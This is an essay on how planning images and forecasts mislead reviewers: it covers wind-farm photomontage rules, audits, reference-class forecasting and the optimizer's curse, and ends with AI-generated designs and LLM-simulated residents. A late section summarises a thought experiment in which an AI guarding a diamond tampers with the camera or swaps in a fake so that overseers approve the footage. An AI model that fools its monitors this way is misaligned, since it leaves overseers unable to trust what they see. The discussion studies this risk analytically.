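Separate research suggests that a comparison can change how much people expect to enjoy something without changing how much they enjoy it. Dunn and colleagues report that Morewedge and colleagues asked people in a room with either chocolate or sardines how much they would enjoy a potato chip. People near the sardines expected to enjoy the chip more, but both groups enjoyed it equally when they ate it.

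Comparison is still useful when a difference matters but people can't feel it. A resident in a park can't tell whether its pond would hold the water from a once-in-20-years storm or a once-in-100-years storm, so a reviewer should compare the two capacities side by side. Hsee and Zhang also recommend comparing candidates for a university place, because the aim is to find the strongest student. Their warning about comparison applies to choices people make for the sake of the experience.

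In one example, a man shopping for speakers found one pair that suited his furniture and another that was ugly. When he listened to both in a soundproof room, the ugly pair sounded slightly better, so he bought it. At home he had nothing to compare the sound with, and the speakers' appearance soon annoyed him so much that he moved them to the basement. The test in the shop was accurate, but it measured a difference he would not notice at home.

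### Asking someone who has been there

People can also predict how much they will enjoy an experience by asking someone who has already had it. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested this with speed dates. Before meeting a man for five minutes, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date. Some had seen his photograph and a short profile, which according to Time included his age, height, home town and favourite film. The others had seen only a number from 1 to 100 showing how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him.

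The women who saw the rating made better predictions. Dunn and colleagues put the reduction in error at about 50%, so a woman who would have been wrong by 20 points with the profile would be wrong by about 10 with the rating. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by a peer, had a similar result. Most people had expected the photograph and profile to be more helpful.

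Nothing suggests that the profile depicted the date inaccurately, but it left out whether the man listened or made people laugh. A woman who had met him had taken those things into account without having to list them. Similarly, someone who has lived beside a square for a year has experienced the deliveries at six in the morning, the wind between the towers and the smell of the bins in August, even if a designer wouldn't have thought to draw them.

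The speed-dating experiment had only 25 participants, and the date lasted five minutes. The rating came from someone who had met the same man, but nobody has visited a proposed park. A council would have to ask people who live near a similar park, and their advice will be less reliable if the two parks differ in an important way. The people who disliked the similar park most may also have moved away.

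People's tastes and needs also differ. An average rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't help a wheelchair user if the place has steps and most of the people who rated it can climb them. Dunn and colleagues mention a film website that lets a 32-year-old woman see how women of about her age rated a film, and a council could break down its survey results in a similar way.

Reports from other people may also correct the habit of focusing on the most obvious feature of a life. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of paraplegics. Students who had never known a paraplegic estimated that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20% and 53%. The survey did not measure paraplegics' actual moods, but the students who knew one had much better evidence.

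The women on the speed dates saw either the profile or the rating, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when they have both. Reviewers would normally have both a picture and a survey, and they might ignore the survey and trust the picture. Gilbert told National Geographic that people find it hard to believe a neighbour's experience could be more informative than "our own best guess".

### How much of the error comes from the questions

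Studies of affective forecasting depend on happiness ratings, and how researchers ask for them can affect the result. Schkade and Kahneman describe a survey in which students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when it came second. Students who had just thought about dating apparently relied on it heavily when judging how happy they were.

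Schkade and Kahneman told half their participants that the survey was about the effect of climate on well-being, but this made no difference to how happy the Californians said they were. A stronger reminder of the sunshine might have led them to report happier lives, but it would also have made the survey a worse guide to ordinary life, in which people don't usually think about the weather when they assess how things are going.

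A more serious objection is that forecasters and residents may be answering different questions. When a student predicts how happy she will be in an ugly house, she may describe how she will feel about the house. A year later, the researchers ask how happy she is in general, and she thinks about her friends and her exams. Both answers could be correct. In a study of predicted feelings about the September 11 attacks, Dore et al. (2016) draw this distinction between someone's general mood and their feelings when they think about a particular event.

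The California study gives this objection some support. Californians expected a difference of 2.45 points in satisfaction with the climate, and the real difference was 2.35. They were far less accurate about life overall. Perhaps people can predict fairly well whether they will enjoy looking at a new lake, but not how much it will improve their lives. But students in both regions greatly overestimated the difference in satisfaction with cultural opportunities, so predictions about specific features aren't always accurate.

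A council choosing between two designs for a fountain may only want to know which one people will enjoy looking at. If it is choosing between a fountain and a bus service, it needs to know how much each would improve residents' lives, and it shouldn't judge that by enthusiasm for a picture of the fountain.

Wilson and Gilbert (2003) defend the ratings with evidence from behaviour. In a simulated dating game, students who imagined losing predicted a worse mood than was reported by students who had learned that they had lost. The researchers also offered both groups a herbal drug that would supposedly improve their mood, and the students who imagined losing chose a higher dose. A misunderstanding about a happiness scale would not easily explain the difference in doses. The difference could still arise, however, if the forecasters were picturing the moment of rejection and the losers had already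 had a few minutes to recover.

Asking the same people before and after an event creates other problems. *Predicting Future Feelings* points out that a prediction can be self-fulfilling, and that people may repeat their earlier answer to avoid examining how they feel. Both would bring the later answers closer to the predictions, so they would hide errors instead of creating them. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing one group's predictions with another group's experiences, as Schkade and Kahneman did, but they need more participants and can't tell how wrong any individual was.

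The size of the error also depends on how accuracy is measured. Dore and colleagues measured both the gap between average predictions and average feelings, and whether the people who predicted stronger feelings later had them. Residents could all overestimate how much they would enjoy a new park, and a council could still use their predictions to identify who would enjoy it most, just as renderings that flatter every scheme equally can leave the ranking of the schemes unchanged.

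Later satisfaction is also an imperfect benchmark because people tend to make the best of what they can't change. In an experiment by Gilbert and Ebert that Dunn and colleagues describe, people chose a print of a painting to take home, and half of them could exchange it within a month. Only those who couldn't exchange their print came to like it more. Neither group had expected being able to exchange the print to make a difference.

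Residents can't exchange a park, so they may grow fond of a mediocre one. If they say in a council survey five years after the opening that they are happy with the park, that doesn't prove the council chose the right design. They might have been just as happy with the design it rejected, and happier still if that design had put the park a shorter walk from home.

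## Which safeguards have been tested

Most safeguards have to work before construction starts, because a town can't take back a park once it is built. Some control how designers make images, while others give reviewers something besides an image to judge by. Few help with more than one kind of judgment. A rule about camera lenses, for example, can help people judge how tall a turbine will look, but not how likely it is to be built or how they will feel about it after five years.

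### Rules for accurate images

In *Guidance for crystal ball gazers*, Sheppard (2001) compared computer visualizations of landscapes to a crystal ball and warned that planners were using them increasingly often, without agreed procedures. He proposed an interim code of ethics for the people who make the images and invited others to test and amend it. Downes and Lange report that he also expected more lawsuits over differences between images and finished projects.

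Scotland's nature agency, NatureScot (called Scottish Natural Heritage until 2020), publishes rules for images of wind farms. According to its *Visual representation of wind farms*, every application that needs an environmental impact assessment should follow them.

SNH (2017) requires a 50 mm lens on a full-frame camera, normally 1.5 metres above the ground. The developer joins several photographs, adds the turbines, and prints the result 820 mm wide and 260 mm high. Each print covers 53.5 degrees of the view and carries an instruction to hold it flat "at a comfortable arm's length".

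At this size, the print has the same scale as if it had been taken with a 75 mm lens. In the earlier example, the 150-metre turbine 3 kilometres away would be about 41 mm high on the print. From arm's length, it would span about one and a half times its true angle. SNH accepts this exaggeration because geometrically correct prints don't necessarily match what people experience on the site.

Good evidence supports the larger scale. In *Accuracy of wind farm visualisations*, people who compared prints with real turbines in Norfolk also found the 75 mm photograph the most accurate. The Scottish format has the further advantage of showing about twice as much of the landscape as a single 75 mm frame. But the Norfolk survey used single photographs of finished turbines, so it did not test the Scottish format as a whole.

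SNH also limits the choice of viewpoint. A Scottish assessment usually has 10 to 25 viewpoints, which the developer must agree with the planning authority and justify. The photographer must not stand behind an untypical tree, or step into a neighbouring field to avoid a hedge that people on the road would normally see. The developer must record the location and photograph the tripod so that anyone can return to the same spot. These rules should discourage developers from choosing the one place where bushes hide a third of the turbines. However, viewpoints must be publicly accessible, so the images don't show the view from inside residents' homes.

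A planning authority can check the scale by asking for the original photograph and laying a template over it, but contrast is harder to check. SNH estimates that the brightest part of an outdoor scene may be 1,000 times as bright as the darkest, compared with about 100 times on a good monitor and 10 times on a print. White turbines can therefore disappear against a pale sky, and image-makers commonly exaggerate them to compensate. SNH allows this if they do it carefully and disclose it, but a template can't show how much exaggeration is right.

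For other kinds of development, the main British guidance is *Visual Representation of Development Proposals* (2019), from the Landscape Institute, a professional body for landscape architects. It recommends matching the effort to the project. An annotated photograph may be enough for a single house, while a large wind farm at a public inquiry needs a photomontage that others can verify. Where time allows, the images should show the scheme when its effect is greatest, such as in winter, when trees are bare. This would correct a problem that Downes and Lange found in Sheffield and Dublin, where the images always showed summer.

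But the guidance covers only technical images for formal assessments, not the artists' impressions or marketing pictures that developers may also use to support an application. A resident could therefore form an opinion from a brochure without seeing the carefully measured photomontage in an appendix.

The Landscape Institute says it revised its draft guidance after more than fifty responses from practitioners and public authorities. Consultation can reveal rules that are unclear or too expensive. To find out whether the rules improve judgment, researchers would have to show people images made with and without them, then compare their answers with responses to the finished project. The institute has been reviewing the guidance since at least January 2024.

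### When the rule itself is wrong

Scotland's earlier rules show how a standard can lend authority to a faulty method. The 2006 version recommended viewing each image from a distance calculated to make the angles correct. A developer could follow this advice exactly and still make the turbines look too small, as the panoramas in Norfolk did. Scottish Natural Heritage replaced the 2006 version only in July 2014, according to its *SNH publishes new guidance on wind farm visualisations* (2014).

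A draft of the new rules, Scottish Natural Heritage's *Visual representation of wind farms* (2013), said that stricter standards "should increase confidence in the images". Greater confidence helps reviewers only if the images warrant it. If a rule makes every turbine look too small, reviewers can't discover the problem by comparing compliant images with each other. Residents will also find it harder to argue that the turbines look too small, because the developer can reply that the image meets the official standard.

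Critics have also challenged the newer rules. The Landscape Institute's *Visualisation of windfarms* acknowledges criticism of the institute's decision to endorse the 2014 version of the guidance, including a review by Alan Macdonald, who has written a book on wind farm images. The institute still considers the guidance fit for purpose.

The Landscape Institute and SNH also disagree about how widely to use the Scottish enlargement. The Landscape Institute treats a 50 mm photograph on an A3 sheet as 100%, and the Scottish print as 150%. Its working group looked at views in several cities and found that an enlargement about halfway between the two suited streets and smaller landscapes better. SNH prefers to use 150% consistently. A flexible rule may produce a better image of a narrow street, but it also lets a developer pick the enlargement that makes a tower look smallest.

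The best lens also depends on what the image is for. In *Best focal length to represent a landscape view*, Palmer, Vanderheyden and colleagues (2017) took seven photographs at each of three viewpoints in County Wicklow, Ireland, with focal lengths equivalent to 30 to 90 mm. People judged how well each photograph represented the context of the view, and favoured a focal length slightly longer than 50 mm. Palmer and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier University of Stirling study, in which the average choice was about 79 mm. The results could both be right, because the Stirling study asked about scale and distance, and a longer lens can make a hill look the right size while cutting off the valley beside it.

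SNH partly solves this by requiring a separate panorama of the existing landscape. The panorama shows the setting, and the larger print shows the size of the proposed turbines.

Even a good rule can fail if people don't view the image as intended. When the 820 mm print fills a phone screen 150 mm wide, the turbine shrinks from 41 mm to about 7.4 mm. From 300 mm away, it spans about 1.4 degrees, half its true angle. SNH tells people not to use tablets or smaller screens, and to enlarge the image to the full height of a normal computer monitor, but a council that puts the image online cannot enforce this.

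### Checking the finished project

Audits compare images of proposed projects with the finished projects. They come too late to help the people who approved those projects, but they can show which parts of later images to doubt. If a firm's last ten images showed trees 12 metres tall and the trees averaged 4 metres when the projects opened, a reviewer should expect shorter trees than the firm's eleventh image shows.

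The studies in Sheffield, Dublin and New York State show that such audits are feasible. But the researchers did not follow the same designers into later projects, so their results can't show whether being audited makes designers more careful. Interest in checking images has long been uneven. As early as 1982, Sheppard's review *Predictive Landscape Portrayals* found that few studies checked whether the images were accurate.

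Downes and Lange think guidelines could do harm as well as good, and would start by asking image-makers to be open with clients and the public about how they produced an image. This would also make audits easier, because someone who knows the viewpoint, the lens and the date the planting is meant to represent can return later and take a matching photograph.

An image can make a promise easier to check. Lewis, Sheppard and Sutherland (2004), in *Computer-based visualization of forest management*, point out that a community can compare a picture of planned logging with the hillside afterwards. The picture may also expose mistakes that people would miss in a map or report.

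Few people in the business have much reason to pay for such checks. Chen, Bowring and Davis write in *Why landscape architects should embrace landscape performance evaluation* that designers rarely evaluate finished landscapes. Waitangi Park, which won a sustainability award in 2008, is one of the few award-winning projects in New Zealand that anyone has assessed. The assessments did not cover water conservation, biodiversity or energy use, which the design was supposed to improve. The obstacles to evaluation include a lack of money and skills, and the risk of a bad result.

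Chen and colleagues compare this to the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if clients can't tell an accurate rendering from a flattering one, an illustrator who draws the traffic may lose work to one who leaves it out. Published audits would give the honest illustrator evidence of accuracy to show clients.

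### Showing what is undecided

An accurate image can still suggest that the designers have settled more than they have. In *Representing Uncertainty in Visualisations of Future Landscapes*, Appleton, Lovett and colleagues give the example of a picture of the countryside that includes wind turbines only to indicate greater use of renewable energy. Viewers may spend their time criticising the size and position of turbines that nobody has proposed, or they may accept the whole scene as inevitable and not comment at all.

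Appleton and colleagues experimented with an image of farmland in the east of England as it might look in 20 years. In their example, the stream would almost certainly be lower, but the turbines were only a vague possibility. They tried colouring or blurring parts of the scene to show how certain each was. Colour distinguished several levels of certainty fairly clearly but needed a key. Blurring was obvious on the turbines' sharp outlines but hard to see on crops, which already had soft edges.

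Both methods can create new misunderstandings. A viewer may take a grey field for dead crops, or a blurred turbine for one in fog. Planning professionals had suggested drawing the less certain parts in less detail, but other research by the same team found that detail helps people imagine a landscape. That research also suggested that an image may look only as realistic as its least detailed part. One sketchy building could therefore make a whole street look unfinished, including the parts the designers have already settled.

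The images were exploratory, and Appleton and colleagues had not yet assigned specific levels of uncertainty to them. The closest evidence about viewers is the hospital room experiment, which supports using a sketch when the whole design is undecided. The experiment doesn't show whether people who see a sketchy building in a detailed street understand that only the building may change. Researchers could test this by showing people such an image and asking which parts are still undecided.

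A written label is clearer, but only if people read it. Hardly anyone in Norfolk noticed the viewing instruction, so a line of small print about the planting may do little. The wording matters too. SNH wants exhibitions to display a notice that visualisations have limits and "can never be 100% accurate". That is true of every image, so it can't help anyone tell good ones from bad. A label beside the trees that reads "We have not chosen these trees" would be more useful.

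Another option is to show a range of possible designs. Developers of offshore wind farms often apply for permission before they have settled the design, so they describe how much it may vary and base the assessment on a realistic worst case. SNH expects them to illustrate several designs from a few important viewpoints. But the worst case may differ from person to person. A few very tall turbines may bother people far inland, while many shorter ones may fill more of the horizon for people on the beach.

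Showing a full range of designs also quickly becomes unmanageable. A street design with six undecided features and two options for each has 2⁶ = 64 possible versions. A council could show two or three that differ as much as possible, but residents may then assume that these are the only choices. Showing the same design at different dates is simpler. Lewis and colleagues include images of a hillside before logging and in years 1, 40 and 80. A similar series for the Marble Arch Mound would have shown that its plants had only about six months to grow.

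### Explaining failure and counting past cases

Reviewers can learn from labels that the trees shown may change, but not how likely the project is to succeed. One way to correct a persuasive story is counter-explanation, or asking people to explain how a different outcome could happen. For example, a reviewer who has read about crowded trams might have to explain why they could run half empty. The reviewer has to think of the reasons, unlike someone who reads several ready-made scenarios.

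Support theory suggests how thinking of reasons for a different outcome could lower a reviewer's confidence in the expected one. Suppose "full trams" has support of 60 and "half-empty trams" has support of 20, so the reviewer judges full trams 75% likely (60/80). If the reviewer then thinks of a competing bus route and a delayed housing estate, support for half-empty trams might rise to 40, and the judged probability of full trams would fall to 60% (60/100).

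That shift isn't necessarily an improvement. If 80% of similar lines fill up, the reviewer was closer before the exercise. In Hu and Simmons's experiments, considering every outcome usually made people more overconfident, though they did not have to explain the outcomes, which may make a difference. A good test would collect many forecasts from people who had written counter-explanations and people who had not, and check the forecasts against events. About 60% of the outcomes that people call 60% likely should happen.

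The exercise takes only a few minutes, but a committee could easily turn it into a formality. A planner who wants the tram line can write a weak account of its failure and then feel more confident for having considered the objections.

Reference-class forecasting bases an estimate on how similar projects turned out. Suppose planners expect a tram line to cost £200 million. They find ten earlier lines and divide each one's final cost by its forecast cost, which gives 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2. The median is 1.25, so a typical cost for the new line would be £250 million. Eight of the ten lines cost no more than 1.5 times their forecast, so a city that wants to be about 80% sure of having enough money would budget £300 million.

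Forecasting a project's cost from the costs of earlier projects avoids the main weakness of a detailed story, which is that it omits problems nobody imagined. The earlier costs already include whatever went wrong, such as a strike, a flood or an unexpected pipe under the road, so forecasters don't have to foresee each problem. The method protects judgments of likelihood, and can also supply the cost that a rendering leaves out.

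The estimate depends on which projects count as similar. If the planners exclude the two most expensive lines as special cases, the estimate for the new line falls to £230 million. A list of finished lines also omits any that cities abandoned halfway. For something as unusual as a temporary hill in central London, there may be hardly any good comparisons. The Mound's final cost was about 1.8 times its forecast, but one case isn't enough to predict the cost of the next city's project.

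A larger budget can also raise the cost, because managers who know that £300 million is available may try less hard to keep spending to £250 million. Finishing within the new budget therefore doesn't prove that the forecast was better. Researchers need to compare the errors of both methods across many projects, using only information available before construction.

Many benefits of past projects were never recorded. A city can use the costs of its last ten parks to estimate the cost of the eleventh, but if nobody measured how much water those parks saved or how many people used them, it can't estimate these benefits the same way. The lack of audits therefore makes it harder to judge how likely a proposed benefit is, as well as how accurately it is depicted.

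### Trying the change in place

In Switzerland, anyone applying to put up a building must first erect poles on the site to show the building's outline. Neighbours can look from their own kitchens, gardens and bus stops to see how high it will be, without worrying about lenses or viewing distances. The poles therefore cover the private views that the Scottish rules leave out.

Poles marking a proposed building's outline mainly help people judge its size and position. A neighbour who sees that the roof will hide the church tower may have a better idea of how much the building will bother them. But the poles let light through, so nobody experiences the shade. They also don't show the materials, the lit windows at night or the extra cars. With only an empty outline to look at, people could underrate a handsome building or overrate an ugly one.

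A temporary street change gives people more to judge than a depiction does. If a council closes a road with planters for six months, residents live with the longer drive, the quieter evenings and the deliveries that can't reach the door. They experience the closure in good and bad weather, on workdays and weekends, and usually while thinking about something else. This should reduce the errors that come from concentrating on one attractive feature.

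Surveys before and after a trial can show a rise in support even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 residents support a street closure beforehand. Six months later, 20 opponents are so annoyed that they don't answer the survey. The same 40 supporters are now half of the 80 people who reply, so measured support rises from 40% to 50%. The council should survey the same people both times and try to reach those who don't reply. It should also survey a similar street that did not change, because support might have risen due to warmer weather or a fall in traffic across the city.

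Even a well-run survey may not predict how people will feel about a permanent change. Residents who know the planters may disappear might adapt less than they would to a permanent street, like the people who could still exchange their prints of paintings. But they may also tolerate an inconvenience for six months that they would resent after five years.

Temporary materials can also mislead people, because plastic bollards and young shrubs may look shabbier than the stone and mature trees of the final design. The trial itself costs money and causes disruption, which may affect people who never wanted it. It works best for things that a council can remove, such as planters, benches and bus lanes. A council cannot try out a tunnel or a tower without building it.

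### Keeping people involved

Fewer people might take part if every safeguard made depictions duller. Lewis and colleagues report that the public often struggles with the maps and text used to consult people about logging in British Columbia. A trained person can easily produce a simple computer line drawing, but others find it hard to picture the landscape from it. A photomontage is much more believable, but its accuracy depends heavily on the artist. Lewis and colleagues think detailed models based on good data can be both realistic and accurate, but these take time and skilled staff to produce.

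Technical reports on wind farms have the same problem. OWEKH's *Evidence Review Note* (2026), from a British hub for evidence on offshore wind, draws on 76 environmental assessments. It finds that the public's understanding of visual impact often differs from expert judgment, and recommends interactive maps, moving images, and reports of about 30 to 40 pages with the technical detail in appendices. Clearer reports won't necessarily change decisions, since most of the projects with significant effects on views still received permission.

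When reports are shorter, the choice of images for the main text matters more. SNH warns that too many viewpoints can distract people from the few where the effects are serious. But a developer who may show only five views has more to gain from choosing favorable ones, so the planning authority needs a say in the selection.

Moving images could show turning blades, which a still picture can't. But they are harder to verify than a print, and SNH does not accept them as a replacement for photomontages. SNH suggests that developers could test moving images against wind farms once these are built, as others have done with photomontages.

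## People reviewing plans and simulations made by AI

A photomontage that follows the Scottish rules is made from a photograph, a survey and a design, so anyone can check it against those sources. An AI image generator can make a polished image from a single sentence, so the image may have taken little work and may not be based on any design.

An ordinary rendering is made from a computer model, so if a resident asks how wide the pavement is, the architect can measure it. In an AI-generated image, the pavement may be just a patch of grey that looks right, and the tram track beside it may bend more tightly than any tram can turn. Written plans have the same problem. An AI can produce a twelve-step schedule for building a tram line, with dates and costs, before anyone has asked a builder for a price.

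Raymond, Nummi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 34 planners in the larger Finnish municipalities for *Uses, opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in participatory urban planning*. The planners said they already used generative AI for creative tasks, including making images and simulations, and thought it could also draft parts of plans. They worried that it might produce incorrect content and that planners might leave decisions to software.

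### Images of real designs and real places

An image generator can also work from a finished design. Theidel (2026), in *A Prompt-to-Image Workflow for Professional Planting Visualisation*, tested how faithfully one depicted a planted courtyard in Paris. Theidel gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the planting plan, the species list, photographs of the plants and a view of the empty planter, and generated five images. The person responsible for the planting design picked the most plausible one, and seven experts rated it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

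The average score across ten questions was 2.34. Lighting scored highest, at 3.00, while plant form scored 1.86 and professional trustworthiness only 1.57. The most serious errors were plants in the wrong state for July and confusion between species. All seven experts preferred the picture from the real project, a collage the designers had made in Photoshop.

This test used one image from a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so it is weak evidence of how well current generators draw plants. It does show that reviewers need something to compare an image with to find such errors. The experts could judge the species and their growth because a real planting plan specified them. Without the plan, they could have said only whether the image looked like a plausible garden.

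Residents who use an image generator to explore ideas usually have no plan to compare the images with. For *WeDesign* (2025), Mushkani, Berard and Koseki held a half-day workshop in Montréal with 29 people, including 14 residents, architects and AI specialists. Participants typed about 440 descriptions of public spaces, and Stable Diffusion XL generated four images for each. Many of the images looked polished but detached from the place. People who asked for particular neighbourhoods sometimes got streets that looked only vaguely like Montréal, or like Europe.

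One participant said that a request for "wheelchair-friendly benches" had produced wheelchairs all over the scene. The generator rarely adjusted the slope of a ramp or the space beside a bench. This error can easily mislead a reviewer, because a picture of a wheelchair user in a square suggests that wheelchair users can reach it.

The workshop also had benefits. Participants found it less dry than an ordinary presentation, and when an image showed a wooden bench that nobody had requested, they liked the idea and asked for wood in later images. An image without a design behind it does little harm at this stage, because nobody is deciding whether to build it. But one of the professionals whom Mushkani and colleagues interviewed warned that "an infinity of images can create expectations too high". The researchers marked the images as conceptual, but did not test whether this kept expectations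 down, and they had no comparison group working with ordinary sketches.

People who know a place well seem better at spotting errors. Virginia Tech describes a study in which Junghwan Kim and colleagues asked 129 people to judge images of three Virginia localities and Washington, D.C. The researchers made the images with DALL·E 2, which Dubey and colleagues had used for their car-free streets. The big cities were recognisable, but Blacksburg, a smaller college town, looked generic, and its university buildings lacked their distinctive local stone. Long-term residents were more critical of the images than newer residents.

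These were images of existing places, so the missing stone was plainly an error. A proposed square doesn't exist yet, so reviewers can only check the street around it. A council could ask a few long-term residents to mark any errors in how the image shows the present street. If the generator has put the wrong church behind the square, reviewers have little reason to trust the width it gives the square. This check doesn't work if the generator has edited a real photograph, because the church will be right whatever the software has added in front of it.

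### The best-looking of a hundred proposals

AI also increases the number of proposals by making images quick to produce. An architect might prepare three schemes for a public square, while software can generate a hundred in an afternoon. With more schemes to choose from, a reviewer will on average pick a better one, but will also overestimate it by more.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the proposal with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value should expect disappointment, even when estimates are right on average. The proposal is probably better than most, but its estimate probably also contains an error in its favour.

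Suppose each proposal has a true value V, and the reviewer sees a score

S = V + E

where E is the presentation error, or how much better or worse the proposal looks than it is. V and E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The scores therefore have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

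The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. To find the winner's expected true value, we multiply its score by the share of the variance that comes from real differences between proposals:

expected V = S × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

Here the share is 1/2, so the winner is worth 1.09. It is well above average, but only half as good as it looks. The highest of a hundred draws is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the other rows of this table:

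| Number of proposals | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

A hundred proposals produce a better winner than ten if the errors stay the same size, though the disappointment also grows. But if the presentation error doubles, the variance of the scores is 1 + 4 = 5, and only a fifth of the winning score is real. That winner looks far better than the others in the table, yet the reviewer would have done almost as well choosing from ten plainer proposals.

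Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate using what we know about proposals in general. In this example, the reviewer would multiply each score by the share of it expected to be real. This lowers expectations, but it can change the ranking only if the errors differ in size. A glossy scheme that scores 4, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, has an expected value of 4/5 = 0.8. A plain scheme that scores 2, with an error whose standard deviation is 1, has a higher expected value of 1.

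Real choices can be less troublesome than this, because a proposal that is much better than the rest will usually win on merit. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for a choice between three options. When their true values are equal, the winner falls short of its estimated value by 0.85 on average. When the true values are 3.0 apart, the average shortfall is only 0.07, and the best option wins 98% of the time. Errors that all the proposals share, such as showing permanent sunshine, don't affect which one wins.

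The bell curve can also make the problem look too mild, because it makes huge errors extremely rare. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is for a market hall that looks attractively open because it has too few columns to hold up the roof. It scores 6 and is worth −5. The chance that the list includes at least one such hall is about 10% with ten proposals and 63% with a hundred. If one is listed, it will almost always win, since the best ordinary proposals score only about 2 to 4. Increasing the number of proposals from ten to a hundred therefore lowers the winner's expected value from about 0.5 to about −2.5.

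Reviewers may not know how many options there were. A developer can generate a hundred schemes and submit only the most attractive. Reviewers should then expect as much disappointment as if they had chosen it from all hundred themselves. They could ask how many versions the developer made and how it chose between them.

### Simulated residents

Software can also choose between plans. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a planning system in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, simulate residents. The simulated residents evaluate a proposal, and an AI planner keeps revising it in response. Each revision is another chance to produce a plan that the simulated residents rate highly but real ones wouldn't like, such as a bus route that looks efficient but stops at the bottom of a steep hill.

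*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such simulations against real answers. In an earlier survey, 843 Americans had rated their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home, on a scale from 1 to 4. Moving the housing closer reduced support by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. The researchers asked eight language models to answer as people with various political views and kinds of housing. Only one, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close enough to the survey result to meet the standard they had set in advance, with a difference of 0.242.

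Qwen understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average. A planner who saw only the average might use Qwen in place of a survey. Changing the order of the questions shifted Qwen's result by 0.367, more than the whole effect it was supposed to reproduce. And because the test included eight models, the closest match may be partly due to luck, just as the winning proposal is.

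Qwen's answers also varied far too little, with about a tenth of the variance of people's answers within a typical group. A council consults residents partly to find out who objects and how strongly. If 15 people in a street of 100 would fight a new hostel and the rest don't mind it, the council won't learn about that opposition from a simulation in which everyone is mildly in favour.

All eight models were fairly small, and the leading models might do better. Planners would still need to test them on subgroups and on the spread of opinion, because the average can look right when both are wrong.

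One possible remedy is to let people correct the simulations of themselves. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build AI agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Each participant reviewed a description of themselves, corrected it and tried out the agent, and most came to feel that it represented them well. The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five situations, such as charging an electric car. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike than the people's.

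Fell calls this process an "overtrust engine" because taking part can increase trust while hiding the disagreement. The study had no group whose agents were built without their help, so we can't tell how much of the trust came from taking part. But it shows that people's satisfaction with their own agents is a poor substitute for comparing the answers.

To test *Intelli-Planner* (2026), a system that uses a language model to rate residents' satisfaction with plans, researchers used something close to that substitute. They asked planning professors and ordinary residents whether they endorsed the reasoning behind the model's statements. Across 50 samples, the researchers reported exact matches of 84% for the professors and 86% for the residents. But someone can agree with a well-written explanation of why pensioners would like a park without knowing what the pensioners nearby want. Cai and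 colleagues' test was harder to pass because the people surveyed had answered without seeing the model's answers.

*Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* used simulated residents and experts to evaluate a digital planning platform for the Finnish city of Turku. The simulated experts reported greater transparency and more meaningful participation. No real resident had participated, so these reports aren't evidence that the platform improves participation. A simulation like this may still help designers find problems, such as a confusing menu, before they ask real people to try the platform.

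### Approving a future from its camera footage

A person can approve a bad plan even when the depiction is accurate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. People often can't follow what the AI proposes to do with the vault's complicated machinery, so they judge a model's predictions of what the vault's camera would record after each possible sequence of actions. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

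Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. The predicted footage is correct in every case, because the camera would show a diamond on its pedestal. The people watching read the footage correctly, but they wrongly assume that it shows what has happened in the vault. The AI need not intend to deceive them. A search for footage that people approve can turn up a fake diamond, just as a search for high scores turned up the market hall.

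More cameras would help, because a bad plan would then have to look good from every angle. Christiano and colleagues think using many independent sensors is sensible, but doubt it would be enough against a very capable AI carrying out complicated plans. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

People would rather get the information from the prediction model. The model must somehow have taken the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so people could train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" But they can check its answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a model that reports what happened gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the footage. The two would differ only where people can't tell which is right. More generally, training an AI on people's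 approval can raise approval without making its work more correct.

The thought experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, but something similar could easily happen in planning. Suppose a council judges designs for a square from five agreed viewpoints, and a developer uses software to find the design that looks best from those five. The software will tend to put the bins, air vents and loading bays where none of the five views show them. All five images could be accurate, yet residents who see the square from somewhere else would look out on the loading bay.

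### Trust in plausible plans

Most faults in AI plans are simple, but people still miss them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people supervised an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using other software. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, wrote step-by-step plans for six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Three of the six plans were faulty. Some participants could edit the plans, and some could check each action as the agent carried it out. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

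Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of people judged correctly whether to trust the faulty plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the correct plans and 87% trusted the faulty ones, so reading the plans apparently did not help them tell the two apart.

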